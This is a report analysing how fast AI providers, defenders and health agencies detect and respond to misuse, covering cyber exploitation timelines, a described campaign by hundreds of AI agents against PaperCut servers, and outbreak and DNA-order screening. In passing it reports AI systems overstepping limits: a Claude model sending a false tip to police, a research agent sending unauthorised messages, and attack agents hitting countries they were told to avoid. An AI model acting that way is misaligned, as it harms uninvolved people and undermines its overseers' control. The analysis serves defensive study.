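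Outside tips are slower still, because somebody else has to notice the misuse and connect it with the provider. They can reveal what the provider cannot see, such as where a text ends up. Anthropic says that it cannot see what an influence operation does once it is live. It learned of one Russian operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group. By then the operation was broadcasting propaganda through a radio station every day. In Kenya, the tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed someone returning to its own platform after earlier misuse. Providers can shorten each other's delays by sharing such findings, but tips will miss harm that victims never trace to an AI model.

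### Dates in disclosed cases

Anthropic's two reports contain more information about what misusers did than about when it noticed them. They give the following dates.

| Case | First misuse | Detection | Action | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage by a Chinese state-sponsored group | Withheld | Mid-September 2025 | Bans over the next ten days | A handful of break-ins among roughly 30 targets |
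| Theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Withheld; one stolen key in use for about three weeks | Withheld | Bans, date withheld | More than a terabyte of data from one company |
| Hacktivist attacks on European politics | Withheld; active in spring 2026 for a month | Withheld | Withheld | Access inside at least 14 organisations |
| Russian state-media articles on Moldova | Withheld; apparently before 28 September 2025 | Withheld | Ban in December 2025 or later | False claims about the president before an election |
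| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Withheld | Possibly 11 September 2025 | Ban in December 2025 or later | At least 8,913 articles, few readers |
| Surveillance of people in Iran and the Gulf | Withheld | Withheld | Ban in June 2026 | No evidence of later stages against real targets |
| Political posts in Kenya | Withheld | After OpenAI's tip, date withheld | Ban, date withheld | No real audience |

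No case has both a date of first misuse and a date of detection, so nobody outside the company can calculate time to detection. The dates do set some minimum delays. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. Moldova voted on 28 September 2025, so if the false claims before the vote came from Claude, as the report implies, detection and response together took at least nine weeks.

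The French case is less clear. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, "when" the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes. That could be the date of the articles or of the discovery. If Anthropic discovered the coordination that day, it took at least eleven weeks to respond, although the sites had still not found much of an audience.

Defenders had little time to respond in the cyber cases. One breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and in another, attackers used a stolen token to take full control of the victim's systems in about three hours. A stolen key worked for three weeks, long enough for many such attacks. The time attackers spend undetected in victims' networks is separate from the time the provider takes to detect misuse. Anthropic had more time to detect influence and surveillance operations, because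 their operators used Claude to plan and build them before reaching anyone. It stopped the Gulf surveillance platform while the platform was still a pilot.

These cases are a poor sample for estimating an average. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and the sample omits any it missed. It also found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, except one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. This could be because its safeguards worked or because it failed to detect misuse.

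A company can also be slow to detect unintended actions by a model inside the company. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. This was not misuse, and the tip ended up as spam. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published that October, covers such actions by its models. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Some of that time may have passed between detection and the report to the police, but the company was monitoring its own activity, so neither customer privacy nor a misuser's disguise hindered it. Long delays are not inevitable, since OpenAI's software took 15 minutes to catch its research agent's unauthorised messages in September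 2026.

### Data retention and privacy

A provider that deletes every conversation immediately can still refuse a request, or assess and block an answer, in real time, but it can't compare today's request with last week's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires stored data, because such misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. By April 2026, the company had completed an internal study of how different retention rules could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Starting with Claude Fable 5, it kept data for 30 days.

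A provider that deletes conversations too soon may never detect some misuse. Suppose a misuser sends one suspicious request every ten days and a reviewer needs to see five to recognise the pattern. The five requests span 40 days, so a provider that keeps conversations for 30 days never has all of them at once, however often it checks. Keeping short notes or earlier flags for longer would help only if some check had noticed the first requests. If a tip arrives on day 45, the conversations from the first two weeks are already gone. With open weights, the provider has no conversations to keep.

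Customers objected to the 30-day rule, especially in regulated industries. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold information that only certain people may see, and adding a company that stores it can mean changing contracts and notifying their own customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the head of a group of large financial institutions, whose members wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could see, and when a person might look. A wider objection is that others could steal or misuse the stored conversations, almost all of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

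*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that entered public beta in November 2026. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. It sends any warning directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its system, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

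The arrangement addresses much of the businesses' objection, and Anthropic adds that it has never trained models on business customers' data without permission. It offers less to private individuals, who don't have their own cloud account or security team. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so nobody could use its stored records to connect misuse across those customers' sessions.

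Handing investigation to the customer also changes the response time. A bank's security staff may recognise a stolen key faster than Anthropic could, since they know what their colleagues normally do. A customer with no one on duty at the weekend will be slower, and a warning achieves little if the person who receives it is the one misusing the model. The hacktivist who attacked European parties rotated among keys stolen from several owners, so under this system each owner's staff would investigate only their own part of the campaign.

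## Cyberattacks: how fast flaws are exploited, patched and intrusions noticed

If a provider fails to stop someone preparing a cyberattack with its model, the software maker and its customers can still repair the flaw before the attacker uses it, or the victim can notice the intruder before he does serious damage. Security firms have recorded time to exploit and dwell time for years. Neither is measured from the misuser's first use of a model, so a developer can't put either figure straight into the rule D + R < H.

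### Coordinated disclosure

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software maker and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days. The maker writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the flaw when the patch is ready or the deadline passes. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. The period just after publication is dangerous because the announcement and the patch both help attackers find the flaw before many users have installed the patch.

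The deadline exists because software makers have a reason to delay patches. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker that then decides when to release a patch. The maker pays the full cost of patching quickly but bears only part of its customers' losses from an attack, so it usually patches later than would be best for society. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the maker, because losses rise once attackers can read about the flaw. In the model, the best deadline therefore generally lies between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy.

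An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the maker can write a patch in 60 days if it hurries but takes 180 without a deadline. While the flaw is secret, attackers who discover it independently do one unit of harm a day. Once it is public and unpatched, attackers do ten units a day.

| Policy | Harm before the patch |
|---|---|
| Immediate disclosure | 600 |
| 30-day deadline | 330 |
| 60-day deadline | 60 |
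| 90-day deadline | 90 |
| Secrecy | 180 |

The result depends on attackers being much less likely to use a secret flaw than a public one. The deadline must also make the maker work faster, or it only exposes customers. And users must install the patch, a step the example ignores. Arora, Telang and Xu added that the best period of secrecy is shorter if some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off a feature.

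AI weakens the first condition. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public patch was available. Open-source projects are especially exposed because many people may hear of a flaw while it is supposed to be secret. If secret flaws did nine units of harm a day instead of one, the 60-day deadline in the example would allow 540 units of harm, only slightly less than the 600 from immediate disclosure. If publication also let half the users protect themselves at once, immediate disclosure would be the better policy, causing only about 300 units.

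AI can also help the maker patch flaws faster. If it cut the time needed for a patch from 60 days to ten, a ten-day deadline would allow only 90 units, even at nine units a day. Faster attackers and faster patches are both reasons for a deadline shorter than 90 days.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. Attackers can also exploit a flaw after a patch is released, on computers whose owners have not installed it. Security specialists call such a flaw an n-day. Published figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict each other, mainly because they cover different flaws.

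*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit fell to −7 days in the 2025 data of Mandiant, Google's incident investigation business, meaning that the first attack came an average of a week before the patch. But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a study by the security firm VulnCheck, found a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). The credit rating firm Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

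| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: mean of −7 days | Time from patch to first known attack | Attacks nobody discovered, and how widely cases vary |
| VulnCheck: median of 80 days | Time from publication to known exploitation, for 495 flaws newly added to its list, whatever their age | Attacks nobody reported, and the number of victims |
| Google: 141 flaws in eight months | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | Older flaws, the speed of attack and the number of victims |
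| Moody's: median of 87 days | Time from disclosure to repair | Whether the attack came before the repair, and any change since February 2026 |

A mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch, so the mean alone doesn't show how many flaws attackers used before a patch existed. For example, if attackers first use nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is −7 days, but the median is ten days, and users had time to install nine of the ten patches. Mandiant's cases are probably less lopsided than this, because Kutscher writes that exploitation before a patch is now routine.

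SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* gives Google's totals for exploited zero-days as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If all 90 are among the 127 exploited flaws Google counted for 2025, zero-days made up 71% of them. VulnCheck's share is far lower, with 28.93% of the flaws it added to its list in 2025 showing evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. That share fell to 23.43%, or 116 flaws, in the first half of 2026.

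Much of that difference comes from which flaws each firm includes. VulnCheck's list is longer, and a third of its 2026 additions affect programs that run websites, many of them add-ons for the publishing software WordPress. The list also includes flaws that attackers began exploiting months or years after publication. Google leaves these out of its count unless disclosure and exploitation fell in the same period.

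VulnCheck's median could fall while the share of flaws exploited by publication day also fell, because the median depends on the middle of the list rather than its earliest cases. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 and 194 that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025. Since early exploitation held steady, the lower median probably reflects changes among flaws that attackers exploited later, for example after two months instead of four. It is therefore only weak evidence that defenders have less time in the first days after publication.

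Google's count of exploited flaws rose by two thirds, from 10.6 a month in 2025 to 17.6 a month in 2026. Disclosures roughly doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so attackers also had more flaws to choose from. According to Greig, Google attributes the rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than to large numbers of new zero-days. One example is a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days.

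### How soon users install patches

Moody's figure of 87 days is for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median for other flaws was 107 days, so users fixed the more dangerous ones only about three weeks sooner. The data came from the security ratings firm Bitsight in February 2026 and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Moody's warned that both attack and repair times may have changed since then.

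Moody's median of 87 days and VulnCheck's of 80 cover different sets of flaws, so the small gap between them doesn't show that patches arrive almost in time. Half of the cases remain unpatched after 87 days, which leaves attackers plenty of targets. If users installed patches at a constant rate with a median of 87 days, 97% of vulnerable systems would still be unpatched after four days, when attackers were already exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw, and 79% would be unpatched after 30 days.

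The US government has tried to shorten this delay for its own agencies. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. It requires federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. ExecutiveGov describes the four criteria that determine urgency:

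- whether the affected system is publicly exposed;
- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities;
- whether an attacker could fully automate the attack;
- how much control a successful attacker would gain.

CISA issued the directive partly because AI increases the number of flaws people find and leaves less time to repair them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, although CISA urges others to follow it. Some suppliers will also have to adapt, because FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, made related rules on handling flaws mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

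Letting agencies defer some repairs makes the three-day limit more realistic. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only about one exploited flaw to its list for every 70 flaws published, so most rushed patches would fix flaws that attackers never use. Identifying the urgent flaws in time is difficult, because an agency learns that a flaw meets the second criterion only after someone has used it to attack another organisation.

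A three-day repair would have come a day before the first exploitation of the BeyondTrust flaw that Google observed. In VulnCheck's data, 116 flaws had evidence of exploitation by the day they were published. A three-day repair would come too late for the first victims of those flaws, but it could still protect organisations that the attackers had not yet reached.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

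Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, the time an intruder goes unnoticed, of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Dwell time averaged 393 days in investigations involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access. By then, a company that keeps its activity logs for the standard 90 days has lost the record of how the intruder got in.

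The figures come from Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks. They exclude intrusions that nobody discovered, so the true delays are probably longer, particularly for espionage. They also exclude victims who never hired Mandiant, who could have found their intruders faster or slower.

Dwell time can be short because the attackers announced themselves, not because the defence was good. Organisations first detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals demand payment after locking a victim's systems or threatening to publish stolen data, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time. Dwell time ends at that announcement, but by then it is usually too late to prevent the damage. Faster ransomware attacks could therefore lower the median dwell time while making victims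 worse off. Organisations that detected intrusions internally did so in about nine days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The 22 seconds in that title is the median delay in 2025 between a break-in by one criminal group and access by a second. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which carries out the theft or extortion. In 2022 the median delay was more than eight hours. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in instead of selling the access later. Serious damage doesn't necessarily follow within 22 seconds, since the second group can start whenever it likes. But defenders can no longer count on an apparently minor infection staying minor for several hours. Mandiant advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent.

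Whether two weeks is a long time depends on what the intruder wants.

| Aim | When serious damage begins | How it grows | What detection on day 14 can still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | When the intruder copies valuable records, sometimes within hours | Mostly at once | Records not yet copied |
| Ransomware | When the attackers destroy backups or lock systems | In a sudden jump, then with each day of lost work | Everything, if the attackers are still preparing |
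| Espionage | When the spy copies the first important secret | Gradually, for as long as access lasts | Later secrets |

Once a thief has copied a customer database, discovering the intrusion after seven days instead of 14 saves none of the records. If a spy takes documents at a steady rate, halving the 122 days to discovery would save half of them, though perhaps not the most important ones.

Backups can reduce the damage from ransomware even if the victim doesn't detect the attack any sooner, though they can't undo the theft of a database. A company with backups that the attackers can't reach may recover in days, so ransomware groups now look for backups and destroy them.

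### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign in August and September 2026 against PaperCut NG and MF, programs that organisations use to manage printing, provides a rare timeline that begins with the attacker's preparations. On 27 August PaperCut (2026) warned customers that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in the programs. Nobody had reported the flaw privately before the first attacks. Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) reports that PaperCut reproduced it using information from a university customer's security team and outside investigators. PaperCut published an emergency patch within a day of its warning and a stronger one less than 19 hours later.

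Another wave of attacks began four days after the warning. GreyNoise, a security firm that studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, describes it in *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF*. The firm traces the attacks to one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who directed hundreds of AI agents. The agents ran on Codex, an OpenAI program that lets a model carry out programming work, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which releases the model's weights. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that another security firm, Blackpoint, independently observed the campaign.

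The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time, were as follows.

| Date and time | Event | Time since the attacker began |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut publishes its first emergency patch | Four days before |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker creates a workspace for the campaign | 0 |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in at a real victim, in Australia | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network | 6 hours 15 minutes |
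| 1 September, 08:22 | PaperCut publishes its third emergency patch | 17 hours 37 minutes |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The agents start the mass attack | 17 hours 45 minutes |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last break-in that GreyNoise recorded | 49 hours |

Once the mass attack began, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Of those servers, 204 were in education, probably because many schools and universities use PaperCut. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but they broke into servers in several of them, including nine in South Africa, so an attacker's own limits on an attack are a poor safeguard.

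The attack took just under four hours to do harm if the first break-in counts as serious damage, and a little over six if only full control of a victim's network counts. The attacker gained full control at only 12 organisations, taking between five and 144 minutes at each. At most of the others, the attacker had not followed up the break-in by the time GreyNoise last looked, although the agents had collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 servers. Many victims may therefore have had days to remove the intruder before the worst damage, but only because the attacker had not yet used the access. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to someone else.

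A web firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack at least once. During the emergency, PaperCut told customers to make their servers unreachable from the public internet, which could protect an organisation before it installed any patch. Temporary protection of this kind shortens the best period for keeping a flaw secret in the Arora model.

It is less clear how well a three-day patching rule would have worked. The first patch came four days before the campaign's first break-in, so an organisation following such a rule would have installed it in time. But in its bulletin, PaperCut identifies the third emergency patch as the one that fixes both flaws used in the campaign, and it released that patch only eight minutes before the mass attack. The earlier patches may have blocked some or all of these break-ins, but PaperCut told customers who had installed either of them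 to update again.

The attack moved too fast for most after-the-fact review by a model provider to catch it in time. The attacker could easily have gone from the first preparations to the first break-in between two daily reviews of conversations. GreyNoise does not say whether the attacker ran the DeepSeek model themselves or used a hosting company. If they ran it themselves, nobody else could have reviewed the requests or cut off access to the model.

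GreyNoise had been tracking attacks on other companies' products from the same internet address since early July, almost two months before the PaperCut campaign, but this didn't stop the campaign. GreyNoise worked around the clock with incident response firms to notify victims, but it did not control the attacker's computers or the model. Its long observation helped investigators reconstruct the attack, but the power to stop it lay with the hundreds of separate organisations running PaperCut.

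Withholding a stronger model might not have prevented the campaign, since the attacker used an open-weight model. Poireault cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Limiting access to a stronger model would therefore probably give defenders only a few extra months.

### Whether AI has changed the speed of attacks

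GreyNoise concluded that language models let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The PaperCut timeline fits that conclusion but can't prove it, because there is no campaign by equally skilled attackers without AI to compare it with. Attackers have also automated break-ins with ordinary software for many years. Evidence from many attacks would be more convincing, but security firms disagree about what that evidence shows.

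Garrity describes AI's effect so far as "real but modest". He gathered 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, including one from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The ratio of exploited to published flaws on VulnCheck's list was about the same in that period, at 1.4%. This suggests that attackers are no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws. It doesn't show how much AI helps attackers, because they can also use AI to exploit flaws that people found without it.

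In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* concluded that AI was "measurably changing" how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. A rise in exploited flaws supports this, but Google is less certain what caused the rise. According to Greig, the researchers called it "possible" that attackers find AI more useful for turning known flaws into attacks than for discovering new ones. More disclosures or better detection of attacks could also have contributed.

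The disagreement may be partly about timing. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. VulnCheck's data end in June 2026, while Google's include July and August, when monthly disclosures passed 10,000. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks. If AI began to make a large difference only in the summer of 2026, VulnCheck and Google could both be right about the periods they studied.

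The PaperCut campaign also shows how AI could greatly increase the number of victims while both of their measures, the count of exploited flaws and the time to exploit, stayed flat. The two PaperCut flaws would add two to the count whether the attackers broke into four servers or 440. The time to exploit would not shorten, because other attackers had started exploiting PaperCut before the AI agents did.

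VulnCheck's next figures will partly test whether AI is making attackers much faster. If it is, attackers should exploit well over 200 of the flaws published in the second half of 2026 within 31 days. If the number stays near 200 while disclosures keep growing, Garrity's view will look stronger. However, the number could rise simply because attackers have more flaws to choose from, even if they work no faster. A better test would compare similar flaws in similar products, measuring the hours from patch to first attack and counting the victims in the following week.

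The most direct evidence would be a record of which attackers used AI, but investigators can rarely tell this from a victim's computer. Blackpoint learned how the PaperCut attacker used AI by reading files in an exposed directory. A more careful attacker would have left fewer traces, and investigators might have mistaken the campaign for ordinary automation.

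## Biological attacks: how fast an outbreak spreads and is noticed

A contagious infection keeps spreading after the police arrest whoever released it, whereas a company that finds an intruder can shut him out of its network. A model provider or laboratory supplier may notice an attacker's preparations, and doctors may notice the patients. Health agencies have timed hundreds of natural outbreaks, so there are good figures for how long doctors and officials take to notice one. Figures for how long it takes to notice preparations are much harder to find, although noticing them probably offers the better chance of preventing harm.

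### Delays between infection and alarm

Suppose a woman catches a new disease on day 0. She feels well during the incubation period and falls ill on day 4. She waits until day 7 to see a doctor, who takes a sample, and the laboratory returns a result on day 10. The clinic reports the case on day 11. On day 16 an official notices several similar cases in one district and recognises an outbreak.

Any of these steps can take far longer. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors spent months misdiagnosing the West African epidemic that began in 2013, which killed more than 11,000 people. For *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) asked officials in five countries what had delayed detection of past outbreaks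 and other health emergencies. The most common obstacle, accounting for 12 of the 41 recorded, was that health workers were unaware of the disease or did not suspect it. Slow laboratory confirmation accounted for four, late sampling for three and patients who delayed seeking care for two. Health workers would probably be even less likely to suspect a disease that no doctor has seen before.

These delays also make an outbreak look smaller than it is. An official who counts positive tests on day 10 is counting people who caught the disease around day 0. If infections double every three days, the true total by day 10 is about ten times higher.

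### How often countries meet the 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Frieden and colleagues proposed a standard for outbreaks called 7-1-7. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. The actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting protective measures in the affected community.

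| Where and when | Events | Detection on time | Notification on time | Response on time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, January 2024–June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The five-country figures come from Bochner and colleagues, and the Thai ones from Watakulsin and colleagues. The five countries chose serious events for which they had data, whereas Thailand assessed every event that met its national criteria, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that Thailand is twice as good. For the diseases that Thai law classes as dangerous, timely detection was lower, at 71%, although officials responded on time in 99% of cases. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* found timely detection in 97 of 134 events in Liberia between January 2024 and June 2025, but a single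 disease accounted for 82 of the 134.

The median time to detection was six days in both the five countries and the later Liberian study, just inside the target. The slowest detection took 157 days in the five countries and 69 days in Liberia. In the five countries, officials began at least one response action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but completed all the response actions within a week in only 49%.

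These intervals differ from the ones a developer needs. For a disease new to an area, the 7-1-7 detection interval starts when the first known patient develops symptoms, so it leaves out incubation. It ends when anyone first records the event in any system, even if nobody with the power to act has seen the record. A developer's time to detection ends closer to notification. The disease can still be spreading after the early actions are complete, so the response time is usually longer than the final seven days.

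### Two decades of detection delays

A 2010 study by Chan and colleagues measured outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) had reported between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public communication. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added five years of data, for a total of 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery fell to 20 days, while the median time to public communication stayed at 32. The two periods overlap heavily, so the medians understate the recent change. The delay before discovery shrank by an average of 5.5% a year over the whole period, according to a separate estimate.

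Laboratory confirmation took a median of 36 days and WHO verification 49. Discovery took a median of five days in the Western Pacific region and 27 in Africa.

Even the 20-day figure may understate how long it takes to recognise an outbreak, because Kluberg and colleagues counted the earliest of several events as discovery. One of those events was a patient's first medical visit, and a doctor can treat a patient without realising that an outbreak has begun. They also left out bioterrorism and laboratory accidents. An attacker might release an infection in several cities at once, which could confuse investigators or alert them sooner.

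### What a week is worth

Suppose ten people catch an infection on day 0 and the total number of infections doubles every three days. After t days the total is 10 × 2^(t/3).

| Day when spread stops | Infections | Infections if spread stops a week earlier | Infections avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 254 | 50 | 204 |
| 28 | 6,451 | 1,280 | 5,171 |
| 42 | 163,840 | 32,510 | 131,330 |

Acting a week earlier avoids 80% of the infections in every row, which is about 200 people for a response on day 7 rather than day 14, and more than 130,000 for one on day 35 rather than day 42. If infections doubled every six days, acting a week earlier would avoid 55%.

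By the same formula, an outbreak growing at this rate would have infected about 1,000 people by day 20, the historical median for discovery, and 16,000 by day 32, the median for public communication. An outbreak that met the 7-1-7 target exactly would have infected 320 people by day 15. All three figures are too low if the days are counted from the onset of symptoms, because the infection has already been spreading for some days by then.

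Detecting an outbreak a week earlier helps only if someone can use the extra time. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* examines the 2009 influenza pandemic. If a laboratory had tested samples from California more urgently, the global alert might have come about a week earlier, on 18 April. By then the virus had already spread throughout Mexico and the United States, partly through Easter travel, and according to the study, even the earliest possible alert would probably not have contained it. An earlier alert could still have given hospitals more time to prepare.

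### Looking for new diseases in sewage

Sewage carries genetic material from the infections of everyone upstream, including people who never see a doctor. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without needing a target picked beforehand, so it could reveal a pathogen that no existing test looks for. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed a worldwide early warning system based on such sequencing.

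The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that grew from this idea, has tried to estimate how many people would have to catch a virus before sewage sequencing detected it. Its paper *Predicting Virus Relative Abundance in Wastewater* defines the central quantity, RA(1%), as the fraction of sequencing reads (short stretches of genetic code) that match a virus when 1% of people have it or caught it that week. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated RA(1%) by combining data from four sewage studies with infection rates for 11 viruses, then used the results to predict the sensitivity and cost of a detection system.

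An example with invented values shows how the prediction depends on RA(1%). Suppose RA(1%) is one in ten million, a laboratory reads a billion fragments from a sample, and the software raises an alarm at ten matching reads. If 1% of the population catches the virus in a week, the sample contains 100 matching reads, so the alarm is raised when 0.1% catch it in a week, which is 1,000 new infections in a city of a million people. If RA(1%) were ten times lower, the alarm would require 10,000 new infections in a week, which would occur about ten days later if infections doubled every three days.

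If the outbreak in this city began with ten infections, it would reach 1,000 new infections a week on about day 21. If transport, sequencing and analysis then took another week, the alarm would come on day 28, when about 6,450 people, or 0.65% of the city, had caught the virus. This is no faster than the 20-day median for ordinary discovery, unless the virus takes more than a week to cause symptoms. Sewage sequencing would therefore help most against an infection that spreads for a long time without symptoms, or one that doctors mistake for a common illness.

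Wastewater sequencing has grown quickly. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes CASPER, a network that collected 1,206 samples from 27 American sites between December 2023 and December 2025. In March 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio put CASPER's public data at 1.3 trillion reads, or about a billion per sample if the two totals cover the same samples. *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), from SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory (now called SecureBio Detection), reported that sequencing had doubled in a single quarter. The group has also expanded its collection of nasal swabs, which sample people directly. But CASPER's 27 sites cover only a small part of one country, and an outbreak that began elsewhere would have to reach one of them before the network could detect it.

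### Noticing the preparation instead

Detecting an outbreak can limit its spread, but someone is already ill by then. Detecting preparations for an attack can prevent it. Time to harm includes these preparations, which can take a long time.

Suppose preparation takes 26 weeks, the release infects ten people, and serious damage means 1,000 infections. If infections double every three days, the outbreak reaches that threshold 20 days after the release, so the time to harm is 202 days. If officials recognise the outbreak 20 days after the first symptoms, it will have reached the threshold before they begin to respond. If a model provider recognises the misuse eight weeks into preparation and the police need another 60 days, they stop the attacker on day 116, 86 days before the outbreak would have reached the threshold.

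Long preparation for a biological attack, like a long cyber campaign, gives even a weak monitor many chances to detect misuse. If each week were independent, a provider with a 10% chance of recognising the misuse each week would have a 94% chance of recognising it within 26 weeks. In practice the weeks aren't independent, and a person who gets what he needs in one session gives the provider only one chance.

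A provider can use classifiers to block dangerous answers, and it can also respond to suspicion about a particular user. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to refuse a wider range of biology questions from people its systems flag as potentially high-risk. This can slow someone down even without proof of bad intent. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is developing ways to pass signs of misuse to the police, which they see as an increasingly important complement to refusals and limits on access. If a model's weights are open, detecting an attack before a pathogen is released depends on what the attacker does in the physical world.

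### Screening DNA orders

Many biology laboratories buy DNA made to order. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. Screening can stop a delivery, and a report to the police can start an investigation while an attack is still being prepared. Screening works whether the customer used a hosted model, an open model or no model.

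Estimates of how widely gene synthesis is screened depend on whether they count capacity or providers. A commonly cited estimate is that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen their orders voluntarily, have roughly 80% of the world's capacity. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both can be true if the largest companies screen and handle most orders, or if some companies screen without saying so. Neither figure measures how well the screening works. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) concludes from several tests that the industry's screening is not yet good enough to stop a determined buyer.

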